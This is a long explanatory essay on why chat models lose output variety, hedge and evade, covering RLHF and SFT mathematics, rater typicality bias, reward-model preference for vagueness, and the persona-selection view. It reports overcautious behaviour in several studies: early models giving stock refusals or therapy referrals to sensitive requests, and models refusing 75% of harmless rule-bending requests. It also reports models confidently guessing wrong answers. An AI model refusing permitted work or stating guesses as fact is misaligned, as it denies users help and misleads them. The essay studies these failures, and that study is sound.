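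An earlier forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, by Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn, made a related argument using a model that completes "We had a" with "wedding" or "party". "Wedding" gets a reward of 1 and "party" gets 0.5. Each time the model outputs "party", its estimate of the average reward drops, so the next "wedding" scores above the estimate and is reinforced again, and this continues indefinitely. Commenters replied that the problem comes from a crude way of estimating the average reward and that a decreasing learning rate would fix it. Turner later added a footnote saying that evidence had led him to think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed, although he still stood by the analysis under its assumptions.

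### Fine-tuning on single answers

SFT uses no reward, but it can also concentrate probability on a single answer. It minimises the negative log-likelihood of the example answer, which reaches zero only when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. If the training data contain one answer per request, giving probability to any other answer raises the loss, however good that answer is. *SED-SFT* (2026) attributes the mode collapse that follows SFT to this effect.

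If half the training examples for a request use one joke and half use another, the model minimizes its loss by giving each joke a probability of one half. In general, SFT pulls the model towards the distribution of its training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tests this by measuring how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. Some models started out less varied than the target data and others more varied. In every experiment, more data brought them closer to the target.

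The narrowing therefore comes from training on few answers. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes part of it to small, curated datasets, on which a model overfits the dominant patterns and neglects the rare ones. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports a similar problem in board games. Standard supervised fine-tuning made models more accurate, but they often lost more entropy than the gain in accuracy required. Training on several optimal moves for each position reduced the loss of entropy but did not eliminate it.

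### Raters who prefer the familiar

Zhang and colleagues argue that the preference data is one cause of the narrowing. They propose that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters favour typical answers even when others are just as good. They call this typicality bias. If they are right, even a perfect algorithm with a perfectly fitted reward model would narrow the output, because the reward model would have learned the raters' bias.

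They tested this on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They collected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, then measured how likely each answer was according to a base model. Raters tended to find the likelier answer more helpful. The fitted weight on likelihood was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07, so this is very unlikely to be chance.

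Among equally correct answers, raters preferred the more likely ones, but these may also have been clearer or better organised. The data therefore do not fully separate a preference for familiar text from a preference for good writing.

To see what the bias does in training, Zhang and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of three terms. In shorthand, without the x and y, the sum is

r = r_true + α log π_ref + ε

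r_true is how good the answer really is, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is a noise term that depends only on the request. The next step is to put this into the formula for the optimum. Since exp[(α/β) log π_ref] equals π_ref raised to the power α/β, the bias multiplies the original probability by a power of itself. The noise term is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels. The result is

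π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Any bias above zero makes γ greater than 1. Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that it applies to whole answers rather than single tokens.

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and γ is 3. Cubing these probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to 78%, 17% and 5%. The first joke's share grows only because it was already the most common.

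The measured weights of 0.57 and 0.65 can't be used directly in this formula, because it uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over tokens, and Zhang and colleagues fitted their weights to the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the sum. With β at 0.05, γ would then be about 1.1, instead of the 12.4 that 0.57 would give. Three equally good answers of that length would move from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 52%, 29% and 19%. Even this conversion assumes that the reward model's scores have the same scale as the fitted ones. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size.

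Like a lower temperature, typicality bias never changes how equally good answers rank in probability. It could therefore have strengthened the preference for 7 that West and Potts's base model already had, but it cannot by itself explain a new favourite, such as text-davinci-002's 97. Zhang and colleagues used their account to develop a prompting method called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers with their probabilities.

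### Does the KL penalty prevent collapse?

One objection is that the KL penalty exists to keep the model close to the reference model it started from. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with such a penalty, the optimal model gives some probability to every answer the reference model could give, and concludes that the penalty avoids mode collapse. The proof is correct, but "some probability" can be one part in 10⁴³, and a model that gives its second-best answer that rarely has in practice collapsed. The result does count against Sinha and colleagues' use of the word "inevitable", because their equation describes training on reward alone, and a penalty changes what the training maximises.

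OpenAI's summarising models showed that an ordinary KL penalty leaves plenty of room for collapse, but the objective limits how far the model can move from π_ref. Staying at π_ref incurs no penalty, so at the optimum the penalty cannot exceed the reward gained. If the average reward rises by 1 and β is 0.05, the KL distance can be at most 20 nats, or about 29 bits.

A higher β would leave less room, but Lanchantin and colleagues point out that it would also hold the model close to one that follows people's preferences less well. The penalty may also matter less than it appears to. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Some recent recipes have no penalty. Lambert lists those for GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 to K3, and says developers feel less need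 for a penalty because verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models.

### The same formula as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum more favourably, as a Bayesian update. In Bayesian inference, a person starts with a prior, the probabilities held before seeing the evidence, and multiplies each by how well that possibility fits the evidence. The formula for π* has the same form. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the updated belief about which answers are good. On this reading, the KL penalty turns RLHF from a search for the highest reward into an update that keeps as much of the original model's variety as the evidence allows, and collapse happens when the penalty is left out.

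This reading doesn't change the numbers, but it helps show when they are unreasonable. Bayesian updating keeps a wide spread of possibilities only if the evidence is weak, and β sets the strength of the evidence. In the example with scores 0.2 apart, the raters' preferences favour the better answer by odds of about 1.2 to 1. With β at 0.05, the formula raises these odds to the twentieth power, as if twenty independent groups of raters had reported the same preference. A developer may have good reasons for choosing that value, but it overstates the strength of the raters' preferences.

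In the same terms, typicality bias is a different mistake. Evidence should add something to the prior, but if raters reward an answer for being likely, the prior is counted again as if it were evidence, for a total of three times when γ is 3.

Korbak and colleagues also separate the question of which distribution to aim for from that of how closely training approaches it. They acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also does not explain why, in real RLHF runs, the reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL distance.

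### Whether training reaches the optimum

Real training may not reach π*, the best solution given by the formula. A network cannot represent every possible distribution, the algorithm uses only a sample of answers, and developers stop training before it converges. If training falls short, the model could be more or less varied than π*.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains how reward training could make the output less varied. With the all-or-nothing rewards of RLVR, lowering β moves the optimum towards what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and its correct ones in their original proportions. The ideal result therefore keeps all the variety among correct answers. But if the network cannot represent the filtered model, a low β penalizes each wrong answer so heavily that the best available approximation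 may be to repeat a few safe answers.

Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers, three of them correct. One model keeps nearly the right proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another gives a single correct answer 88% of the time and is wrong 2% of the time. The objective ranks the second model higher for any β below about 0.06, although the first is much closer to the ideal.

This also helps with a disagreement about the direction of the KL penalty. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the loss of variety on reverse KL's tendency to settle on some peaks and neglect others, while GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target distribution. A perfectly flexible model would reach the target with either direction of KL, so the objection to reverse KL applies only to the extent that real models lack that flexibility.

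In an experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, training seems to have narrowed the output more than the reward required. They asked Llama 3.1's smaller chat model for random people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, and it named more than one in ten of them Astrid. They then trained it with DPO, sorting answers into preferred and rejected only by whether the format was right. The names did not affect the reward, so the optimum would have left their proportions roughly unchanged. The model's variety fell anyway, and it fell further when the training used fresh answers from the model as it changed.

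Other evidence suggests the opposite. Lambert describes research in which reinforcement learning, among the many solutions to a new task, tended to find ones close to the original model, even without a KL penalty. SFT moved models further and made them forget more. Theory alone therefore cannot settle which stage of post-training removes the most variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that this stage differed between two versions of Olmo 3 that had gone through the same three stages.

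## The view that hedging and evasion are learned from the training data

Reward training can explain why a model favors a few answers over the rest, but not why so many of those answers are noncommittal, because the mathematics is the same whatever the answers are. The second explanation is that the model learned when to avoid committing itself from the raters' judgments and example answers in its training data, and now does so even where a direct answer would be better.

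### What OpenAI told its raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the earliest account. It introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with SFT and then RLHF, with about 40 contractors as raters. In one of the paper's examples, InstructGPT hedged on a question with a fairly obvious answer: what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed? It replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed factors such as the density of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might crack or be obliterated. GPT-3's answer was worse, since it said the cannonball would bounce off because pumpkins are strong magnets.

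Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model would have learned that preference. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they chose the prompts to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it was. A direct test would have two groups of raters compare the same answers, with only one group told to reward humility, and train a separate model on each set of ratings.

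Rewarding humility can go wrong because raters who cannot see how certain a model is can only reward humble wording. In another example, InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Its response began with a disclaimer that there is no clear answer, much like text-davinci-002's response when Janus asked whether bugs are real. But it then cited some invented experts who believe a sock helps the brain out of its altered state.

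### Evasive answers to harmful requests

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran into a stronger version of the problem in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked to a model that offered two replies at every turn. Workers collecting helpfulness data picked the better reply. Workers collecting harmlessness data tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, so that the researchers could explore the model's weaknesses. In training, the other reply counted as the preferred one.

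Each conversation continued from the reply the worker had picked, so the harmlessness conversations tended to get worse as they went on. They contained plenty of examples of what to avoid but, after the first turn, almost none of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. The model could probably score well on such requests just by detecting them and replying with something like "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than being helpful.

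Many of the project's early models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. If a user expressed any displeasure, the models recommended therapy or other professional help. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Harmlessness scores were already near the top of the range in the comparison data, but helpfulness scores were not. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem.

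These early models show how the first two explanations can work together. The data made a refusal or a referral to a therapist the safest reply, and heavy optimisation made the model give that reply nearly everywhere, though neither would have been enough alone. Bai and colleagues report that by changing the balance between the two goals, they could get models that avoided every sensitive topic or models that almost always engaged. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that RLHF makes models evasive regardless of the data.

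Even the improved model was inconsistent. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it apologised and said it was "just an AI assistant with no opinion on subjective matters like beauty". When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it again said it had no opinion, but then explained US law and concluded that "in short, yes", they should be allowed to under that law. Yet it flatly rejected the claim that people with mental illness are crazy.

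### Training a model to explain its refusals

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's next attempt, changed the feedback. It attributes the earlier evasiveness to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. Anthropic wanted a model that would still refuse to help with such requests but always engage with them and explain its objections.

The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it harmful requests. The model answered, criticised its own answer according to a written principle, and rewrote it. They used the rewritten answers for SFT. Next, a model compared pairs of answers to harmful requests and judged which better satisfied one of 16 principles, chosen at random each time. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. This produced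 about 183,000 comparisons, which the researchers combined with about 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness to train a reward model. They then used the reward model for ordinary reinforcement learning.

The researchers describe the resulting model as "virtually never evasive" and support this with sample answers. They had also changed their instructions to the crowdworkers who evaluated the models. When two answers were equally harmless, workers were now told to prefer the one that explained itself over the one that evaded. Under this instruction, the older kind of model, trained on human harmlessness data, was rated less harmless late in its training. The researchers suspect that it was becoming more evasive, which the new instruction penalised. If so, whether evasion counts as good behaviour can depend on one sentence in the instructions. But the researchers had also hired workers from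 a different company, so the instruction may not explain all of the change.

The new models no longer evaded hostile prompts, but when the researchers trained them for too long, they began to answer most of these prompts with new stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". One reply to a question about white supremacy firmly rejected the idea, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Human raters' taste for evasion cannot explain these phrases, because the feedback on harmlessness came from a model. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did training on less extreme preference scores.

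### Reward models that favour vague answers

Reward models can favour noncommittal text even when nobody asks for humility or caution. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features that reward models might overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. By vagueness they mean making many general claims instead of a few specific ones. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer is that it "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being".

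The researchers built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both answers in a pair were rewrites. The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature and asked three people to judge each pair. They then compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data.

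On vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half the pairs, so they matched people's choices no better than chance. The result for jargon was similar. The models preferred lists about 90% of the time, but so did people, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of pairs. Users may therefore want lists, at least when they see one answer at a time, but they mostly do not share the reward models' preference for vagueness. Three commercial chat models that the researchers used as judges also favoured vague answers more than people did, so replacing human raters with models would not necessarily solve the problem.

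The origin of this preference is less clear. When only one of two answers in a sample of the training data contained a list, raters had picked that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Reward models seem to have exaggerated small imbalances like these. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague answers less because general statements are harder to prove wrong. They did not test this explanation, which would also explain why a hedged answer can be safe.

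Their remedy gives better evidence that the data matter. They took pairs in which neither answer was vague, made the rejected answer vaguer, and trained the reward models further on these altered pairs. Disagreement between the reward models and people over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, and the models' scores on a standard test of overall quality barely changed. Preference data can therefore weaken a reward model's bias toward vague answers. The study did not train chat models with the corrected reward models, so it doesn't show how much less vague the chat models' answers would become.

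### Refusals in newer models

The kind of evasion seen in 2022 has become less common, at least on some tests. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tests models on yes-or-no questions and moral dilemmas that involve people from particular demographic groups, and reports how often each one refused or gave an unusable answer. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, failed to answer 99% of the yes-or-no questions. The other eight models answered nearly all of them. A version of GPT-4o from the same year as Gemma failed on only 0.4%, so age alone does not explain the difference.

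When a puzzle replaced the direct mention of the group, Gemma's refusal rate dropped from 99% to about 3%, even with the easiest puzzles. The model may have failed to solve the puzzles and so not known which group the question was about. Either way, the explicit wording triggered the refusals, not the underlying moral question. This is consistent with a habit learned from examples of sensitive questions.

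Models also rarely refused to write about political topics. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models in 16 languages to write supportive, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics, including gender, immigration and climate change. They found 790 refusals among about 74,000 passages, or roughly 1%. However, the passages were news articles and similar texts, and a model that will argue either side on request may still decline to give its own view.

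The models did not always help both sides equally. A judge model compared matching passages for and against each position and found 14.5% of the pairs uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change the share was between 25% and 40%, and all 11 models leaned the same way. Two other judge models rated fewer pairs uneven, so the overall rate depends on the judge, but all three found the lean on the same topics and in the same direction. The models come from nine developers in five countries, so they are unlikely to share a lean by chance. Training on the same web text or feedback from similar raters could produce it, and the study cannot distinguish between these causes.

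Models still often refuse requests that involve breaking a rule. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested models from seven families on invented cases in which a user wanted help getting around a rule that was unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models declined 75% of the time, even when the request involved nothing dangerous. They often discussed why the rule should not apply and refused anyway. This is over-refusal, but it isn't evasion in the sense used here, because the model engages with the question. Training data that mostly paired rule-breaking with refusal and contained few bad rules could explain this result, but that is a guess, because the paper measured only behaviour.

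### Phrases copied from other chatbots

A model can also pick up a disclaimer without any rater rewarding it. Web data for new base models includes chatbot text, which can contain phrases such as "As an AI language model" and "I'm just an AI assistant". A model can also learn these phrases through SFT on answers from existing chat models, as with Olmo 3, because the training teaches it any disclaimers those answers contain.

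Copying would explain why models from different companies use the same phrases, and why a base model may describe itself as a chatbot. It would also mean that a developer could stop rewarding evasion and still pass it on through examples written by a model trained in 2022. Filtering out those phrases would remove the most obvious cases, but the cautious tone of the surrounding answer would be harder to find.

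It is uncertain how much of a given model's hedging comes from copying. Two developers who give their raters similar instructions might independently end up with similar disclaimers. To separate the causes, someone would need to train otherwise identical models with and without chatbot text and compare how often they hedge.

### Too much confidence about facts

Chat models mostly don't express uncertainty about facts. They would if raters simply liked uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that were in use in 2023. Without special instructions, the models expressed certainty or uncertainty in only about 5% of answers. When prompts encouraged such expressions, the models used phrases like "I'm certain" in about 20% of answers and phrases like "I'm not sure" in about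 14%.

The answers with confident phrases were wrong 47% of the time, and those with uncertain phrases 68% of the time. The wording therefore gave some information about accuracy, but far too little for a user to rely on. Leaving out such phrases doesn't solve this. In a separate trivia experiment, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with a confident phrase.

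Zhou and colleagues traced the overconfidence to RLHF. The base models they tested used more uncertain phrases than confident ones, and so did text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained without RLHF. Text-davinci-003, which had RLHF, used more confident phrases than uncertain ones. The researchers then had a public reward model score answers to questions about capital cities, varying how the answers began. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, answers with confident openings 0.82 and answers with uncertain openings −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between plain and uncertain answers means raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time.

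Real raters were much less consistent. In the datasets used to train the reward model, uncertain phrases appeared in 4.47% of the answers that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected answers. Raters therefore mildly disliked expressed uncertainty and did not particularly like expressed certainty. The reward model seems to have turned this mild dislike into a heavy penalty, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues found with other features. However, the test used short, artificial answers, which may have exaggerated the penalty.

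This seems to contradict the InstructGPT account, in which raters rewarded hedging. *The Polite Liar* (2025) agrees with Zhou and colleagues that raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty, but it reports no measurements of its own. But the datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined did not include InstructGPT's comparisons, and the raters may have had different instructions. The text-davinci-003 result does suggest that any reward OpenAI's raters gave for humility was not enough to make its models cautious on exam questions.

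Models still guess too much, although the rate varies widely. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent model-testing firm, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put this rate at 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. If each model had answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol would have answered about 37 of the other 40 wrongly, and GPT-6 Astra about 20.

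The newer model's accuracy did not fall, so developers can evidently make a leading model guess less without sacrificing accuracy. But a model can also have a low rate without knowing much. In early September, the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably knows few of the answers and rarely tries to give one.

### Why models hedge on opinions and guess at facts

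Chat models may hedge more on opinions than on facts partly because raters disagree about opinions but agree that they want correct facts. Suppose raters are evenly split on a political question and compare an answer that takes a side with one that sets out both views. If raters who share the first answer's opinion prefer it 60% of the time, and those who oppose it prefer it 10% of the time, it wins 35% of the comparisons overall. An answer that took the other side would do equally badly.

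Under the Bradley-Terry model, the balanced answer then scores about 0.62 points higher. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.05, the optimal policy makes the balanced answer about 240,000 times as likely as the committed one. The numbers are invented, but they show how a model could almost never take a side even though half the raters would usually have preferred that it did.

With facts, raters want the same thing but often can't check whether they are getting it. A confident wrong answer looks as good to them as a confident right one, and an admission of ignorance looks worse than either. Automatic checking catches the wrong answers but can still encourage guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. The main AA-Omniscience score instead subtracts a point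 for each wrong answer, so the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average. Guessing then raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

On this account, whether a model hedges depends more on the subject and wording of the question than on the model's chance of being wrong. Gemma's refusals fit this well, and so does the sock answer, which combined a hedge with invented facts. The pumpkin answer is a problem for this account, because the question was neither controversial nor hard to judge. The instruction to reward humility explains that answer better than disagreement among raters does.

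Early models could already hold back when they were unsure of a fact. When Ouyang and colleagues told their models to reply "I have no comment" if they weren't certain of the answer, the RLHF models tended to give truthful but uninformative replies instead of confident falsehoods, while GPT-3 did worse. At least some of the guessing is therefore a default that an instruction can change.

### When holding back is justified

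An answer that expresses uncertainty isn't always a hedge in the sense used here. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss, and an answer that says so is as definite as the question allows. For factual questions, researchers can check whether expressed uncertainty is justified by comparing it with accuracy. The uncertain answers that Zhou and colleagues collected were wrong about two thirds of the time, so most of that caution was justified. The larger fault was that many other answers didn't express uncertainty when they should have.

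Moral and political questions often have no verifiable answer, and there are good reasons for a chat model to keep its opinions to itself. Unlike one person sharing a political opinion, a widely used model would repeat the same opinion in millions of conversations, often to people who treat its plain statements as reliable. The opinion may also be less settled than it sounds. Amayuelas and colleagues measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its own arguments for and against a position. The wording of the request accounted for 88% of the variation, so a single answer is a poor guide to what view, if any, a model holds.

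An answer that declines to take a side is not necessarily balanced. In the same study, after setting aside the variation due to wording, the researchers attributed 62% of the rest to the language of the prompt and only 12% to the choice of model. Two people who ask for a neutral account in different languages may therefore get accounts that lean differently, and neither can tell. Giving both sides equal weight is also misleading on questions that evidence can settle.

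A model can withhold its opinion without being evasive, provided its answer makes this clear and still sets out the arguments. Reticence about values becomes harmful when it extends to questions of fact or to practical help that a user needs.

### What developers now ask for

Developers have begun to put this distinction in writing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists needless caveats and refusals based on unlikely harms as failures, and asks Claude to avoid deliberate vagueness. On divisive political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer its own opinions. This reticence is for questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

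OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The first version, published in 2024, included the defaults "Assume an objective point of view", "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and "Express uncertainty". A major revision in 2025 grouped its rules on honesty and fairness under the heading "Seek the truth together". According to thezvi's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the revision kept the rules on objectivity and uncertainty and added that no topic is off limits. Most of the document is guidelines that users and developers can override, so a user who wants a firmer answer can ask for one.

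These documents also shape the data that models learn from. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible responses. The constitution can therefore influence training much as OpenAI's instructions to its raters did in 2022, and it carries a similar risk. A person or model applying a rule about contested questions has to decide which questions are contested. If they treat too many as contested, the model being trained will learn to hold back on questions that have clear answers.

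## The view that the model has inferred a character

The third explanation is that the model has inferred from its training what sort of speaker the Assistant is, and writes what that speaker would say about any subject. Noncommittal opinions, mild jokes and tidy poems would then have a common cause. This would also explain why Janus found narrow output in stories about lawyers and chatbots, a subject that OpenAI's training examples probably didn't cover. If the model had only learned to hedge on sensitive subjects, its other answers should have stayed as varied as before.

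### Making an assistant with a prompt

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used a prompt alone to make base models of up to 52 billion parameters voice an assistant. The researchers put the same 4,600-word prompt before every user's request. It contained fourteen sample conversations they had invented, in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate.

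The prompt changes which continuations are plausible without changing the network, which still predicts the next token. The dialogue format makes a reply more likely than, for example, the rest of a forum post. A description of the assistant and the sample conversations make a patient, well-informed speaker more likely than a rude or ignorant one. After fourteen conversations with such a speaker, the most plausible fifteenth has the same speaker. Askell and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the models without a prompt, because those models would probably have broken the format or failed to end their turns. A shorter prompt with only one conversation worked, but raters liked the results somewhat less.

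None of the fourteen conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. The prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, and on about fifty test questions about harm, the larger models did better with the prompt than without it. Askell and colleagues attributed this to the "personality" that the prompt gave the AI. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the researchers wrote the test questions themselves and larger models did somewhat better on their tests even without a prompt. Still, the prompt seems to have given the models a trait it never demonstrated, along with those it did.

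The prompt also made the assistant hedge. Its full text, which jareddk published as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, describes an assistant that is "humble-but-knowledgeable" and adds caveats when it isn't entirely sure, but doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful. In at least five of the conversations, the assistant hedges or sends the user elsewhere. Asked about Bangladesh's June 1996 election, it first recommends Google or Wikipedia because its memory is "a bit hazy". When pressed, it correctly names the winning party and its 146 seats, then asks the user to double-check. Two of the researchers had written all this in an ad hoc way, before they had any tests to run. This early assistant was therefore cautious because they had imagined it that way, with no raters or reward model involved.

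Training can make such a character permanent. Askell and colleagues explain why fine-tuning a model on the prompt's text isn't enough. If a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, the model predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning the model on that list teaches it that such lists are common, but gives it no reason to begin its next text with 64. They therefore trained a copy of the model to make the same predictions without the prompt as the original made with it, a method they call context distillation. Raters preferred the prompted model to the copy only about 53% of the time, so the copy had taken on most of the assistant's manner without having the description or the conversations in its prompt.

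### From authors to simulators

The idea that a language model infers who is speaking is older than ChatGPT. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model trained on text by many people with conflicting beliefs can infer an author's beliefs and aims from the opening of a document and use them to predict the rest. The model therefore need not blend all those people into one voice.

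In *Simulators*, a forum post from the same year, Janus compared the base model to a simulator. *preface to simulacra and simulators* explains the comparison using simulators of markets or ecologies. The input text sets the starting conditions, and the model predicts how the writing might have continued from there. Janus called the characters in the text simulacra, to distinguish them from the simulator that produces them.

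Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds extended this to chat models in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). In one example, a chat model plays twenty questions and is supposed to have thought of an object. If the user gives up and generates the final reply several times, the model may name a different object each time, because it had never settled on one. Each object is consistent with its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that many characters are likewise possible at the start of a conversation, and that each line rules some out.

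However, a model may infer more than a single speaker. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls it implausible that large models simulate only an author, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. A hedged answer might therefore lead a model to infer a cautious setting, such as a company's help page, as well as a cautious person. Such inferences also depend on the information the model already has. In the paper's example, a model is told that Evan Hubinger, one of the paper's authors, has left the San Francisco Bay Area. With little other information about him, the model might infer that he went home to his family. If its information includes the fact that he grew up there, it might instead infer that there had been an earthquake.

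### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues set out the most explicit version of this view, which they call the persona selection model. Base training gives the network a distribution over personas, including many different ideas of what the Assistant might be like. Post-training then acts as evidence about which of them is right. When the developer trains the model to give answer y to request x, personas that would probably have given y become more likely, and those that would have said something else become less so. In symbols,

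P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) × P(y | x, persona)

This view also uses Bayes' rule, but it assigns probabilities to speakers, so a change in the likely speaker changes the answers to every request. In the Bayesian reading of RLHF by Korbak and colleagues, the probabilities belong to the possible answers to one request, so the update has no implications for other requests.

There are reasons to expect training to work this way. According to a longer version of the argument on Anthropic's alignment blog, nearly all post-training data are conversations between a user and the Assistant, whose answers are ones a knowledgeable, ethical person could have given. The base model can already simulate such people, and adapting that ability is probably easier for the network than learning a new way to behave from scratch. The persona selection model also accounts for some odd slips. Marks and colleagues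 describe a case in which Claude promised to bring Anthropic employees their snacks in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. No developer would have trained Claude to say this, but a human shop assistant in a story would naturally say it.

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant's traits explain everything a chat model writes, or that post-training teaches nothing new. In their account, the Assistant need not be one consistent character, because post-training leaves a distribution over personas, which the conversation can shift further. A chat model can also drop the character, or play it badly because it lacks the necessary skill. Anthropic's blog also describes a stricter theory, in which fine-tuning only updates the base model's beliefs about its context, but calls it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

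### How one hedged answer could change the rest

An invented example shows how this could produce hedging. Suppose a base model finds three kinds of speaker plausible as the Assistant: a blunt expert with probability 0.5, a cautious spokesperson with 0.2 and a joker with 0.3. To a question like the one about bugs, they would reply "there is no one answer" with probabilities of 0.02, 0.4 and 0.01. The chance of getting this reply is then

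0.5 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.093

or about 9%. The developer now trains the model on one such answer. Multiplying each speaker's prior by the probability of the answer gives 0.010, 0.080 and 0.003. Divided by their sum, these become 11% for the expert, 86% for the spokesperson and 3% for the joker. On a fresh question of the same kind, the chance of a hedge is now about 35%.

A direct answer is much weaker evidence against the spokesperson, because the spokesperson also answers directly 60% of the time. After that single hedge, it would take six or seven direct answers to bring the probability of the spokesperson back to about 20%. A developer whose training examples are mostly direct could therefore still end up with a cautious Assistant, if the few hedges are ones only a cautious speaker would write.

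The loss of variety follows from the same numbers. The update reduces the effective number of speakers, calculated from the entropy, from about 2.8 to 1.6. If each of the three speakers would tell a different joke about coffee, the model's jokes will become less varied even though the training data contained no jokes. But this removes only the variety between speakers. If the spokesperson knows fifty jokes and likes them equally, the model can still tell all fifty. Explaining why a chat model tells one joke five times also requires that the character have fixed habits or that something else narrowed the model's choices.

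In this example, the chance of a hedge also cannot rise above 40%, however many hedged answers the developer adds, because even the spokesperson hedges no more often than that. Ordinary imitation could take the rate close to 100%. text-davinci-002 assigned more than 99% probability to most tokens in its stock reply about bugs, so choosing among moderate speakers can't fully explain that reply. Either the base model already contained a speaker who almost always talks like that, or post-training made the chosen speaker more extreme. Marks and colleagues allow for the second possibility when they say that post-training refines the Assistant as well as selecting it.

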